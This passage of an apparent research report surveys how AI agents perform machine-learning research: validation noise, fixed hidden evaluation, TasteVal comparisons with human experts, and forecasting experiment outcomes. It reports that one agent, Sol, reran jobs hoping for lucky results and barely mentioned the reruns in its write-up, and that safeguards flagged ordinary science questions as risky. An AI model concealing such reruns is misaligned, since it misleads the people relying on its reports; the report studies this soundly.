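At first, the safeguards worked without the user being notified. Anthropic had made them visible by 11 June, according to an update in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). An earlier edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the first version of the safeguards, according to a changelog entry from the same day.

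Fable 5 also caused problems for other testers, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes. In their evaluation, it flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response, so the testers had to distinguish the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those Opus helped with.

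If similar safeguards intervened during InnovationEval, both Fable 5's failure to improve on the baseline and its result when given the paper would understate its ability. Its score is therefore weaker evidence than Sol's, which Anthropic's safeguards could not have affected. Sol also fell far short of SDPO and reran jobs in the hope of a lucky result, so the overall finding does not depend on Fable 5. Limits on a model's research ability would not explain why its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, though they might explain a poor method.

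### When validation scores stop being informative

Picking the run with the best score can mislead an agent even if it never repeats a run on purpose. When a tree search submits the best of perhaps hundreds of scripts, the winning validation score is probably partly due to luck. The search can also base many later runs on one lucky result.

In 2025, Toledo and colleagues gave agents 24 hours for each data-science competition. AIDE's validation score rose throughout, but its score on the hidden test levelled off and then fell slightly. An agent tracking only its validation score would have seen no reason to stop.

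The researchers found that guiding the whole search by test scores, which the agents could not see, would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9.4 percentage points for Monte Carlo tree search and by 16.6 for AIDE. AIDE's greedy rule probably made it more vulnerable to noise, because the current leader is often the script with the luckiest score.

Using the test scores only to choose the final submission would have added 9 to 11.6 points. This would have closed the entire gap for the two agents with less greedy search rules and more than 60% of it for the greedy ones. The agents had often found a better solution than the one they submitted, and more compute for the search would not have fixed that.

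These figures somewhat exaggerate what an agent could gain in practice, because choosing the best test score among many solutions means that part of the improvement is luck on the test. Luck also accounts for part of the gain from a simple remedy that Toledo and colleagues tried. They took the three solutions with the highest validation scores and counted the best test result among them, which added about 10 points.

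Benchmarks have started to measure this gap directly. In AutoResearchExam, Bespoke Labs gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks. The agents work from validation scores, but the benchmark ranks them by how quickly their hidden test scores improve.

### A fixed and hidden evaluation

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), a Meta group that includes several of the same people, later found in *AIRA2* that much of the problem came from how agents scored their own work. Their agent tests candidates on eight GPUs at once. In earlier systems, each script could divide the data in its own way and report its own score, so a script could look good because it had drawn easy validation examples or because its scoring code had a bug. In some cases, a bug produced a perfect validation score, and the search made no useful progress afterwards.

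AIRA2 takes the scoring away from the agent. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data once and uses the same division for every candidate:

1. The agent trains its models on 80% of the data.
2. A separate program scores each candidate on another 10%. The agent sees the score but not the correct answers, and the search uses this score to choose what to develop next.
3. The last 10% plays no part in the search. The system uses it only to choose the final submission.

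To measure the effect, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the same agent on 30 data-science competitions, both with this procedure and with ordinary self-reported scores. Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The table shows the average percentage of human entries each version beat.

| Time per competition | Self-reported scores | Fixed, hidden evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4% | 59.9% |
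| 24 hours | 56.8% | 71.8% |
| 72 hours | 56.3% | 76.0% |

The paper's text reports a benefit of 13.0 percentage points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than these averages imply. The two extra days, or 384 GPU-hours per attempt, brought no improvement with self-reported scores but raised the result by about four points with the fixed evaluation.

Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding bad outcomes. After 24 hours, the two versions won gold medals at almost the same rate, 32.2% with the fixed evaluation and 30.7% without it. The difference was larger for medals of any kind, 57.8% with it and 46.5% without. This fits the idea that a bug or lucky split occasionally ruined an attempt, while other attempts went well under either procedure.

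The earlier decline in test scores came mainly from inconsistent scoring. Researchers had previously blamed overfitting, in which repeated selection fits the solution to the validation examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked this by choosing the final submission with the same 10% that had guided the search. Overfitting to those examples should have made the test results worsen over time, but they kept improving and were almost as good as when the system used the untouched 10%. Overfitting could still become a problem in longer searches.

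The experiment removed the whole procedure at once, so it does not show how much the fixed division, the outside scorer and the hidden answers each contributed. Still, the procedure reduces noise without extra training runs. Every candidate is scored on the same examples, so none can benefit from an easier set. The main drawback is that the agent cannot train on 20% of the data.

A hidden evaluation would have caught only part of the problem in InnovationEval. In a data-science competition, the agent submits predictions from a trained model, so a lucky seed that produces a better model is a real advantage. In InnovationEval, the agent had to deliver a training method, and the next person to use it would not get the same luck. Checking a method requires retraining with new seeds, and each run takes as much compute as the original.

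## How do agents' choices compare with those of human researchers?

In early comparisons, agents beat human experts on small budgets and lost to them on large ones. METR saw this in RE-Bench, its 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks, where agents gained less from larger budgets than people did. METR still described current agents this way in July 2026.

METR has also proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human below that budget and less above it.

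METR estimated the horizon using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied that cutting the training time by 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR made six attempts with agents, starting from a version that trained in about 86 seconds. The agents spent more than $10,000, but their estimated horizons were $0 to $3,000. At roughly $2,500 per 1%, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.2%, or one second.

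GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to set new records, but their final versions were no faster than the baseline when METR tested them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, though METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes.

METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, a second $1,000 buys much less improvement than the first, while a person can move on to other kinds. This would explain the crossover, but not why agents have this limit. They might choose poor experiments, or choose good ones and implement them badly.

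### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal, published in October 2026, to compare agents' choices of experiments with those of human researchers. The participant, either a model or a human expert, describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent called the Coder implements it. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and is not told whether the participant is a person or a model.

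The participant can watch the training curves while an experiment runs and cancel it at any time. When the experiment ends, the participant receives a report with the validation score. The Coder may not suggest what to try next or interpret the results, and it must refuse an experiment description that leaves out something important. Two monitoring models enforce these rules. One rejects vague or overly technical descriptions, and the other checks the reports for advice and leaked test scores.

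Each attempt is limited to 40 H100-hours of compute and 120 hours overall. Only time when the GPU is busy counts toward the 40 H100-hours, so participants can think between experiments without using up compute.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models cannot train on them, but they published one unused task. In it, the participant chooses 500 million tokens of training text for a small language model from a pool of about 5 billion. The pool holds raw web pages in nine languages, with about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, yet each language counts equally towards the score. An obvious first experiment gives every language the same share, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The participant must then decide whether to filter out low-quality pages, how often to repeat the languages with less text and how to order the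 documents.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. The experts then worked under the same budgets as the models, with the same Coder and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

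The baseline is hard to beat because it is, on average, the best of three expert attempts, while a model's result is an average over six attempts per task. A model that matches the baseline is therefore probably better at these tasks than a typical expert in the study.

### Two ways to compare with an expert

The compute multiplier compares how much GPU time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

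compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach the score ÷ model's GPU-hours to reach the score

The expert's and the model's attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. The attempt that ended with the lower score counts as having taken all 40 hours. If the expert finishes at 60% accuracy and the model first reached 60% after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2x. If the model finishes at 52% and the expert passed 52% after 8 hours, the multiplier is 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2x.

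A multiplier of 2x means that reaching the same result takes half as long on the same GPU. It does not mean that half as many GPUs could reach that result in the original time.

The performance multiplier ignores how long the work took and compares only the final scores. Its zero point is a deliberately weak solution that involves no judgment:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − weak solution's score) ÷ (expert's final score − weak solution's score)

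If the weak solution reaches 40% accuracy, the expert 60% and the model 65%, the performance multiplier is 25 ÷ 20, or 1.25x.

Jaffe and Sherburn combine compute multipliers across attempts and tasks using the geometric mean, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average to 1x. Models far from human level are harder to compare. A very weak model may never reach even the expert's first score, and the comparison doesn't measure any progress a very strong model makes after passing the expert's best score.

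Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with a reference of similar age: GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5.0. They convert the results into multiples of the experts' efficiency, using models that can be compared with two neighbouring references. If a new model were 0.9 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 2.5 times as efficient as the experts, the new model would score 2.25x. The newest models' scores depend partly on this conversion, but the trend hardly changes when Jaffe and Sherburn compare every model directly with the experts.

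### The newest models against the best human attempts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models. The table shows some of them at their highest tested reasoning setting, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column gives the number of experiments each participant proposed per attempt.

| Participant | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 23.6 |
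| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22.4 |
| Best human attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | 37.2 |
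| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) | 22.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) | 84.8 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The other three models that scored ahead of the experts could really be level with them or slightly behind. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. A different set of tasks would move all the models up or down together, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

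Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best available models doubled about every 14 months. Since GPT-5.2's release that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). The doubling time stays close to 3 months when Jaffe and Sherburn leave out the two newest models or change how they link the references.

The crossover that METR described did not appear in these results. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if each attempt had ended earlier, Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0x and 2.4x at every budget from 10 to 40 hours. They also saw no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more GPU time. On the four tasks where they plotted scores against total cost, Opus 5.5 outscored the experts for less money throughout, so it had no expenditure horizon within the budgets they tested.

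METR's agents started from code that people had already optimised for over a year, whereas TasteVal's tasks were new and started from a weak solution, so more of the easy gains were probably still available in TasteVal. The two tests also used different models, so the change in results since METR's test is due partly to progress and partly to a different kind of problem.

### Why final scores show no such acceleration

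The performance multiplier has kept to its 14.6-month doubling since 2023, with no statistically significant change of pace. The gap between the two measures is clearest when the same models are set side by side:

| From | To | Performance multiplier grew | Compute multiplier grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 | 3.2 times | about 9 times |
| GPT-5.2 | Opus 5.5 | 1.6 times | about 8 times |

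The likely reason is that scores climb quickly at the start of an attempt and then flatten, so a small lead in score on the flat part of the curve corresponds to many hours of GPU time. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that gets the full score in 20 hours is only about 11% ahead at that point, but it has a compute multiplier of 2x.

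Recent models have reached that flat part, so some of the acceleration in the compute multiplier could come from the shape of the curve, even if the models' underlying judgment is improving at the same rate as before. The steady trend in final scores is uncertain too. In a statistical test for a change of pace, the strongest evidence was for a change on the same date in December 2025, but a change that size could easily occur by chance (p = 0.12).

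Both measures are accurate. For a laboratory short of GPUs, reaching a known level in half the time is valuable even if the final result is only slightly better. But the 3-month doubling does not mean that agents' results have become twice as good every three months.

### How people and models spent forty hours

The best human attempts proposed about twice as many experiments as the leading models' attempts. Excluding proposals that the monitor rejected, the experts ran about 43 experiments and Opus 5.5 ran about 23. If each used the full budget, the experts averaged 0.9 GPU-hours per experiment and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.7.

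The experts typically changed one thing per experiment, which makes it clearer what caused a result and lets them stop a bad idea without also stopping a good one. Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely gave up on an idea partway through, and when it cancelled an experiment, the cause was usually a bug. The experts cancelled 5.4 experiments per attempt, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5, 0.6 for Fable 5.1 and 0.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

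People were also better at telling real improvements from random variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

The models had worse habits than the experts but got better results, perhaps partly because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with little noise in the scoring, so skipping repeats did less harm than it would elsewhere. As the example with 20 runs showed, testing many ideas once can be the best use of a small budget. The experts' caution should be more useful where single runs are noisy or where others will build on the result.

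The experts also asked for more information. Participants could ask another model about the Coder's progress, for instance whether a silent job was slow or stuck. All 24 experts did so, with a median of 28 questions each. Only 69% of the models' attempts included any questions, and the median among those was four.

Newer models used the end of their budget better than older ones. In 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts, the test score of its chosen solution still improved after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 mostly ran sweeps around their first working solution. The strongest models were also good at picking the best of their own solutions. Mid-range models more often chose a final solution that scored well on validation but did worse on the test.

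### Did anyone invent anything?

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to know whether the models' success came from new ideas. They took 540 solutions that models had picked as their final answers, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort them into four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- Composed: a new combination of published components, each used essentially as published.
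- Modified: at least one borrowed component has a structural change.
- Invented: at least one structural component does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments counted as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn then had about 1,600 more experiments, including failed ones, labelled in the same way. These came from the most efficient attempts, and none of them counted as invented either.

Of the experts' final solutions, 72% were composed, 20% were tuned, 8% were modified and none were invented. The models' more efficient attempts looked similar. Most solutions from attempts above 0.5x were composed, while most from attempts below it were tuned. Models before GPT-5.6 Sol rarely produced modified solutions, at most one in 30.

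The labels come from a single language model, which could have missed an obscure paper or set a very high standard for invention. Still, no expert met that standard, so the labels cannot show that people are more inventive than agents. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for either to develop a new method, or combining known techniques may have been the sensible strategy. InnovationEval is a better test of invention because it starts from a method that people did invent, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell far short on that test.

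### More time to think

A model's thinking uses tokens, but it could save GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 5.0. Its compute multiplier was 0.58x at low reasoning effort, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at the maximum.

They also built a scaffold that made the model keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks in this comparison, the extra thinking made Opus 5.0 about 1.38 times as efficient as it was at its ordinary maximum setting and raised the total cost by 53%. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

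The model's behaviour changed in ways that make a real benefit plausible. Before an experiment, it often wrote down a numerical prediction and listed the results that would make it stop early. Pakhomov and colleagues' harness also made agents set stopping criteria in advance. The model also searched the literature much more widely, and its cancellations rose from 1.3 to 3.4 per attempt, closer to the experts' rate.

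If further tests confirm the gain, laboratories could use cheap tokens to get more out of scarce GPUs. But with a single GPU at $2.50 an hour, the tokens can easily cost more than the compute they save. Spending on tokens makes more sense for experiments that occupy hundreds of GPUs.

### One agent for both jobs

Real research agents usually write their own code and can read their logs directly. Separating the participant from the Coder might therefore have hidden some of the models' ability. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks.

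The agent scored 0.80x alone and 0.84x with the separate Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone cost about half as much, at $101 per attempt compared with $190. When alone, the agent launched roughly three times as many training runs but scored its solutions only about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to mistake noise in the validation score for improvement.

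The result suggests that the division did not reduce Opus 4.8's performance much. The model had similar results with far more training runs, which also suggests that running more experiments is not enough to make better use of the same GPU time. The comparison covers only one model, so others might respond differently. It is also not exact, because the Coder used a lower reasoning setting than the agent that worked alone.

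### When the scoring rule is hidden

In the ordinary tasks, every experiment returns a score on a validation test that closely resembles the final test. Human researchers often have no such score and must work out how to measure progress themselves.

Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that had no validation set, validation scores or scoring function. The instructions mentioned a hidden final score but did not define it. Opus 5.0's efficiency multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant on its own, but both multipliers fell by more than half.

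The experts did not attempt these versions, so the lower multipliers compare a model that had no score to follow with people who had one. Experts would presumably have done worse without a score too. The figures show how much the models depended on the score, but not whether people's performance would have dropped less.

In almost every attempt, the agent built its own test. Opus 5.0 often assembled one from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part were often a poor guide to its scores on the real test. Choosing how to measure progress is itself a research decision, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, seems to have handled it better.

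### How much the 2.3x can support

Nobody outside the project can inspect or try the eight tasks. This secrecy protects the benchmark from contamination, but readers also can't judge whether the tasks favour models in some way. The published example looks like a realistic research problem, although, like all the tasks, it gives much faster and clearer feedback than research usually does. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes, and one GPU is enough for development.

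These conditions suit an agent that tries many reasonable ideas and uses the scores to decide what to try next. A poor choice wastes an hour or two, and the agent can usually see the mistake in the next result. If runs took as long as Amazon's recommendation experiments, an agent would have far fewer chances to correct itself.

The models' results are unlikely to come from cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model audit every attempt, checked the flagged cases by hand and discarded solutions that broke the rules. No final solution from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at maximum effort broke the rules. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving it out for everyone barely changed their multipliers.

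The setup may have suited the models better than the experts. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiment descriptions, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for leaving out details, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU-hours as the experts learned what the system required. Rejected descriptions used no GPU time, so they should not have affected the compute multiplier directly, but they probably took up some of the experts' time and attention.

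TasteVal compares models with experts who could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, though people in research jobs can. An expert working with Opus 5.5 might do better than either alone.

An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time and all the supporting agents, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. For the cost of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best solution, so the results may understate what agents can achieve for the same money.

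The saving in GPU time is tiny by comparison. At $2.50 an hour, the full 40 hours cost $100, and a multiplier of 2.3x would save less than $60. At this scale, nearly all of the economic advantage comes from replacing the expert's labour. Compute efficiency would become the larger advantage only if it also held for experiments whose compute costs far more than the labour of designing them.

### Is compute efficiency the same as research taste?

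Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal gives every participant the problem, so it covers only the last two abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn call these "experimental research taste" and treat them as a multiplier on compute. Mahajan and colleagues (2025) had similarly argued in an earlier benchmark, *TastyBench*, that a model with good taste learns more from less compute because it picks the right experiment.

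One can object that TasteVal measures skill at optimising a metric rather than taste. Researchers often use "taste" to mean judging whether a question is worth asking, or whether a popular benchmark still measures anything useful. TasteVal participants never have to make such judgments, because the task includes both the question and the measure of success. The absence of inventions and the models' loss of efficiency when the scoring rule was hidden both support the objection. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute progress on their tasks mainly to shallow or moderate optimisation.

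Optimising a metric requires judgment, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. Every participant had the same Coder and the same score to optimise, yet their efficiency ranged from 0.01x for the older models GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B to 2.30x for Opus 5.5. Models that mostly adjusted settings were at the lower end. Deciding what to try and learning from the outcome evidently made a large difference.

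Defining taste through results also avoids a weakness of asking people what they prefer. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (2026) uses people's preferences between proposals for AI safety research, with 92 pairs written by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time, and found that models agree less often. But unlike the models, the human raters could discuss and revise their choices, and they agreed more often than chance only after doing so. If experts can't agree on which proposal is better without discussion, a model's disagreement with them is weak evidence of poor judgment.

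A third approach compares models' proposals with what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste*, by Shanshan Zhong, Chen Xu and colleagues (2026), gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models matched human research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison covers the choice of problems and methods, which TasteVal leaves out. But a model can also score well by predicting fashions, and a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would lower its score.

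The results of these benchmarks are compatible. Opus 5.5 can be more efficient than the best experts at improving a given score while models are still worse than researchers at proposing what to study. "Compute efficiency on well-defined problems" would be a more accurate and less contentious name for what TasteVal measures.

In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 reached 0.84x, close to the best expert attempts, and its final scores were level with theirs. But in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer, it wrote the two papers that human graders rejected.

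## Can models tell which experiments are worth running before running them?

A run wastes compute under the value-of-information calculation if the agent can already predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn see prediction as a skill that supports research taste, because a researcher who predicts well can reserve GPU time for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

Even imperfect predictions help, because agents write candidates much faster than they can test them. If an agent has fifteen candidates and each takes an hour to train, finding the best one by experiment takes fifteen hours. A few minutes of reasoning can be worthwhile even if it leads to a choice only modestly better than a random one.

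### Fifteen candidates, one run

In *AI Research Preference Models*, a group from Meta and the University of Oxford built this kind of judgment into AIRA-dojo, the tree-search agent from Toledo and colleagues' 2025 work. Normally the agent writes one modification of its best solution so far and runs it. In the new version, each step works differently:

1. The agent writes 15 modifications independently of one another.
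2. A language model compares them two at a time. For each pair, it reads both plans and both programs, along with earlier solutions from the search and their scores.
3. The winner of each comparison goes through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament. Fourteen comparisons leave one candidate.
4. The agent runs only that candidate.

The model is prompted to pick the candidate more likely to lead to the best eventual score, so it can choose a good idea with a fixable bug over a tidy but limited one.

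A second version ran pilot experiments before choosing. The pilots were limited to five minutes and used the same GPU time as the search. At first, the model running them often stopped with much of its time unused. The researchers addressed this by telling it that it had 45 minutes and having another model propose the most informative next pilot.

They tested both versions on 20 machine-learning tasks that used text or tables, giving the agent 24 hours on one H200 GPU and ten attempts per task. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, both wrote and judged the candidates, so the gains cannot come from using a stronger model as the judge. A score of 0 matches the worst result any agent had obtained, and 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark came out.

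| How the agent chose among the candidates | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24.0 |
| By reasoning about them | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| By reasoning, with pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best validation score | 0.748 | n/a |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best test score | 0.759 | n/a |

Both versions matched the unguided agent's final score with more than a third less GPU time. The pilots slowed the search at first, so reasoning without pilots is better when GPU time is short. These times exclude the time the model spent thinking, which was about 40 minutes over a full day in the version without pilots. Counting it lowers that version's final score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

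The last two rows show how much a perfect choice at each step could achieve. They are not practical methods, because only the chosen candidate's running time counted towards the 24 hours. Reasoning alone achieved about 42% of the gain shown in the first of these rows, and pilots about 70%. But even perfect choices would have added less than 0.08 to the score, so better selection can't do much for an agent whose candidates are all mediocre.

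The statistical evidence is positive but weak. On a randomly chosen task, an attempt with reasoning alone had a 59.2% chance of beating an unguided one, and an attempt with pilots had a 59.1% chance. The lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals were 50.7% and 50.2%, just above the 50% expected if guidance made no difference. Pilots had a higher average score than reasoning alone, but the two chances are almost identical, so it is uncertain whether pilots add any improvement. These results come from one scaffold, one model and one benchmark.

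### How often the comparisons are right

The researchers also tested the comparisons separately, on 1,000 pairs of solutions from earlier searches. Both solutions in a pair came from the same parent, and the correct answer was the one whose branch eventually reached the higher test score. GPT-5 was right 64.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each about 67.4%. When Opus read all three models' arguments and made the final decision, accuracy rose to 69.4%. Five-minute pilots, run with GPT-5, raised it to 78.5%.

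These figures exclude near-ties, which are common in practice. On a similar set that included them, GPT-5 scored only 59.0% with its best prompt. The correct answers also favour solutions with good early scores, because the earlier searches spent more time on them and so gave their branches more chances to do well.

Even modest accuracy helps in a knockout tournament. If the model is right in 67% of comparisons, the best of 15 candidates, which usually has to win four rounds, wins the tournament about 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a random pick. At 78.5% accuracy, it wins about 39% of the time.

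The models judged better when they relied on evidence. They chose correctly 81.2% of the time when their explanations cited five or more scores from earlier solutions, compared with 65.1% when they cited none, although the cases with more cited scores may have been easier. Their choices were slightly worse when they made arguments about model architecture, which fits the complaint that agents pick designs that sound good.

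### Why rank candidates instead of forecasting scores?

The researchers had found in early trials that language models were unreliable at forecasting scores. But an agent that can run only one candidate just needs to know which is best, and it can know that without forecasting scores accurately. If a model predicts 80% and 82% for two candidates that actually score 70% and 72%, both forecasts are 10 points too high, but the model still ranks the candidates correctly.

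Ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, though, and some decisions depend on their size. The winner of a tournament may be only slightly better than the current solution, or worse. An agent needs at least a rough forecast of the improvement to decide whether to run anything, or whether a large gain justifies a six-day run.

### Forecasting the result of an experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting directly. They took 1,173 experiments, some proposed by people and some by models, from 120 TasteVal attempts on four tasks. For each experiment, a model read the task, the experiment's description, and the earlier experiments in that attempt with their scores, then predicted the new validation score.

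A miss of one point means little on a task where scores jump around and a lot on one where they barely move. The measure therefore compares each miss with the usual change in score:

scaled error = distance between predicted and actual score ÷ average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt

If scores had been changing by 2 points between experiments and the prediction is off by 1 point, the scaled error is 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn capped each error at 2 so that a few very bad predictions would not dominate the average.

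As baselines, predicting that the score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best so far gives 0.561. No predictor can be perfect, because the same experiment scores differently each time. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even someone who knew every experiment's true average would have an error of 0.211. The lowest possible error is probably higher, since this estimate ignores differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

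Models have closed about half of the gap between the last-score rule and this floor, so their error is roughly 0.41. The share is about 43% if the gap is measured from the better of the two simple rules.

The error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap in October 2030 (95% interval: October 2029 to December 2031). Compute efficiency on TasteVal, by contrast, has been doubling every three months. Better score forecasts therefore seem unlikely to explain most of that acceleration, unless small improvements in forecasting greatly change which experiments a model chooses. The 2030 date is a long extrapolation, and it would move earlier if forecasting sped up the way compute efficiency has.

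### How useful is a mediocre forecast?

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict a program's score after a single change. Three models had proposed 288 such changes on eight data-science tasks, implemented them and run each one once. The five models saw the original program, its score and the exact change before making each prediction.

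Their main measure is R², which is 1 when predictions line up perfectly with results and 0 when the two are unrelated. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the candidate that a model ranks first will on average have √R² times the best candidate's advantage over an average one. The last column of the table converts this into compute by showing how many candidates from a list of 15 an agent would have to pick at random and run to find one equally good.

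| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction | Share of the best candidate's advantage | Random runs needed to match its first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% | 5 to 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% | 4 to 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% | 4 to 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% | 2 to 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% | 2 to 3 |

So a forecaster that explains only half of the variation in outcomes can still save an agent several runs per step. The real saving is probably smaller, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to get a wide range of outcomes. An agent's own candidates are all meant to help, so their scores should be closer together and harder to rank.

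All five models underestimated large effects. Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 60% of the size of a large effect, and Kimi K3 about 20%. These underestimates do little harm to a ranking of experiments, but an agent that used the forecasts to decide whether ambitious experiments were worth the compute would reject too many of them.

Accuracy also varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, and an agent starting on a new problem can't tell how accurate its predictions will be. One proposal made the regularization of a dog-breed classifier ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop sharply, but it improved substantially. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the apparent prediction errors are noise.

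### When predictions replace real runs

Some systems use predictions in place of results. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on records of about 497,000 programs, including many that crashed. The model predicts what a new program would print if run, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. On programs it had not seen, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training.

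Their agent runs a program only when the predictor's confidence is low or when the program is predicted to set a new record. It is more willing to skip programs that are predicted to run successfully, because successful programs take far longer than ones that crash. With the predictor, the agent's average results were up to 22.1% higher, and it spent less time on real runs.

The predictor was trained on the same 17 tasks that Ko and colleagues tested it on, so part of its accuracy comes from familiarity with them. Guessing a typical score for the task came within 5% of the true score for 55.2% of programs, compared with 78.1% for the predictor. A research agent working on something new would start with no earlier scores from its task.

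Relying on predictions also creates a problem like the one with lucky seeds, because an agent that always picks the candidate with the highest predicted gain will tend to pick candidates that the predictor overrates. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, ran into this when they trained a model to propose better ways of training language models. They wanted predictions because testing every proposal would take too much compute. In their example, the method could require 25,600 proposals, which would take more than 1.1 million GPU-hours to test at 45 GPU-hours each.

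Lin and colleagues had another language model use a set of real results to predict each proposal's gain. As training went on, the proposals moved towards whatever the predictor overrated. A predictor given only the original results eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. Lin and colleagues fixed this by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and giving the predictor the new results. Predictors therefore still need some real experiments, particularly on the proposals they rate highest.

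### From single runs to whole projects

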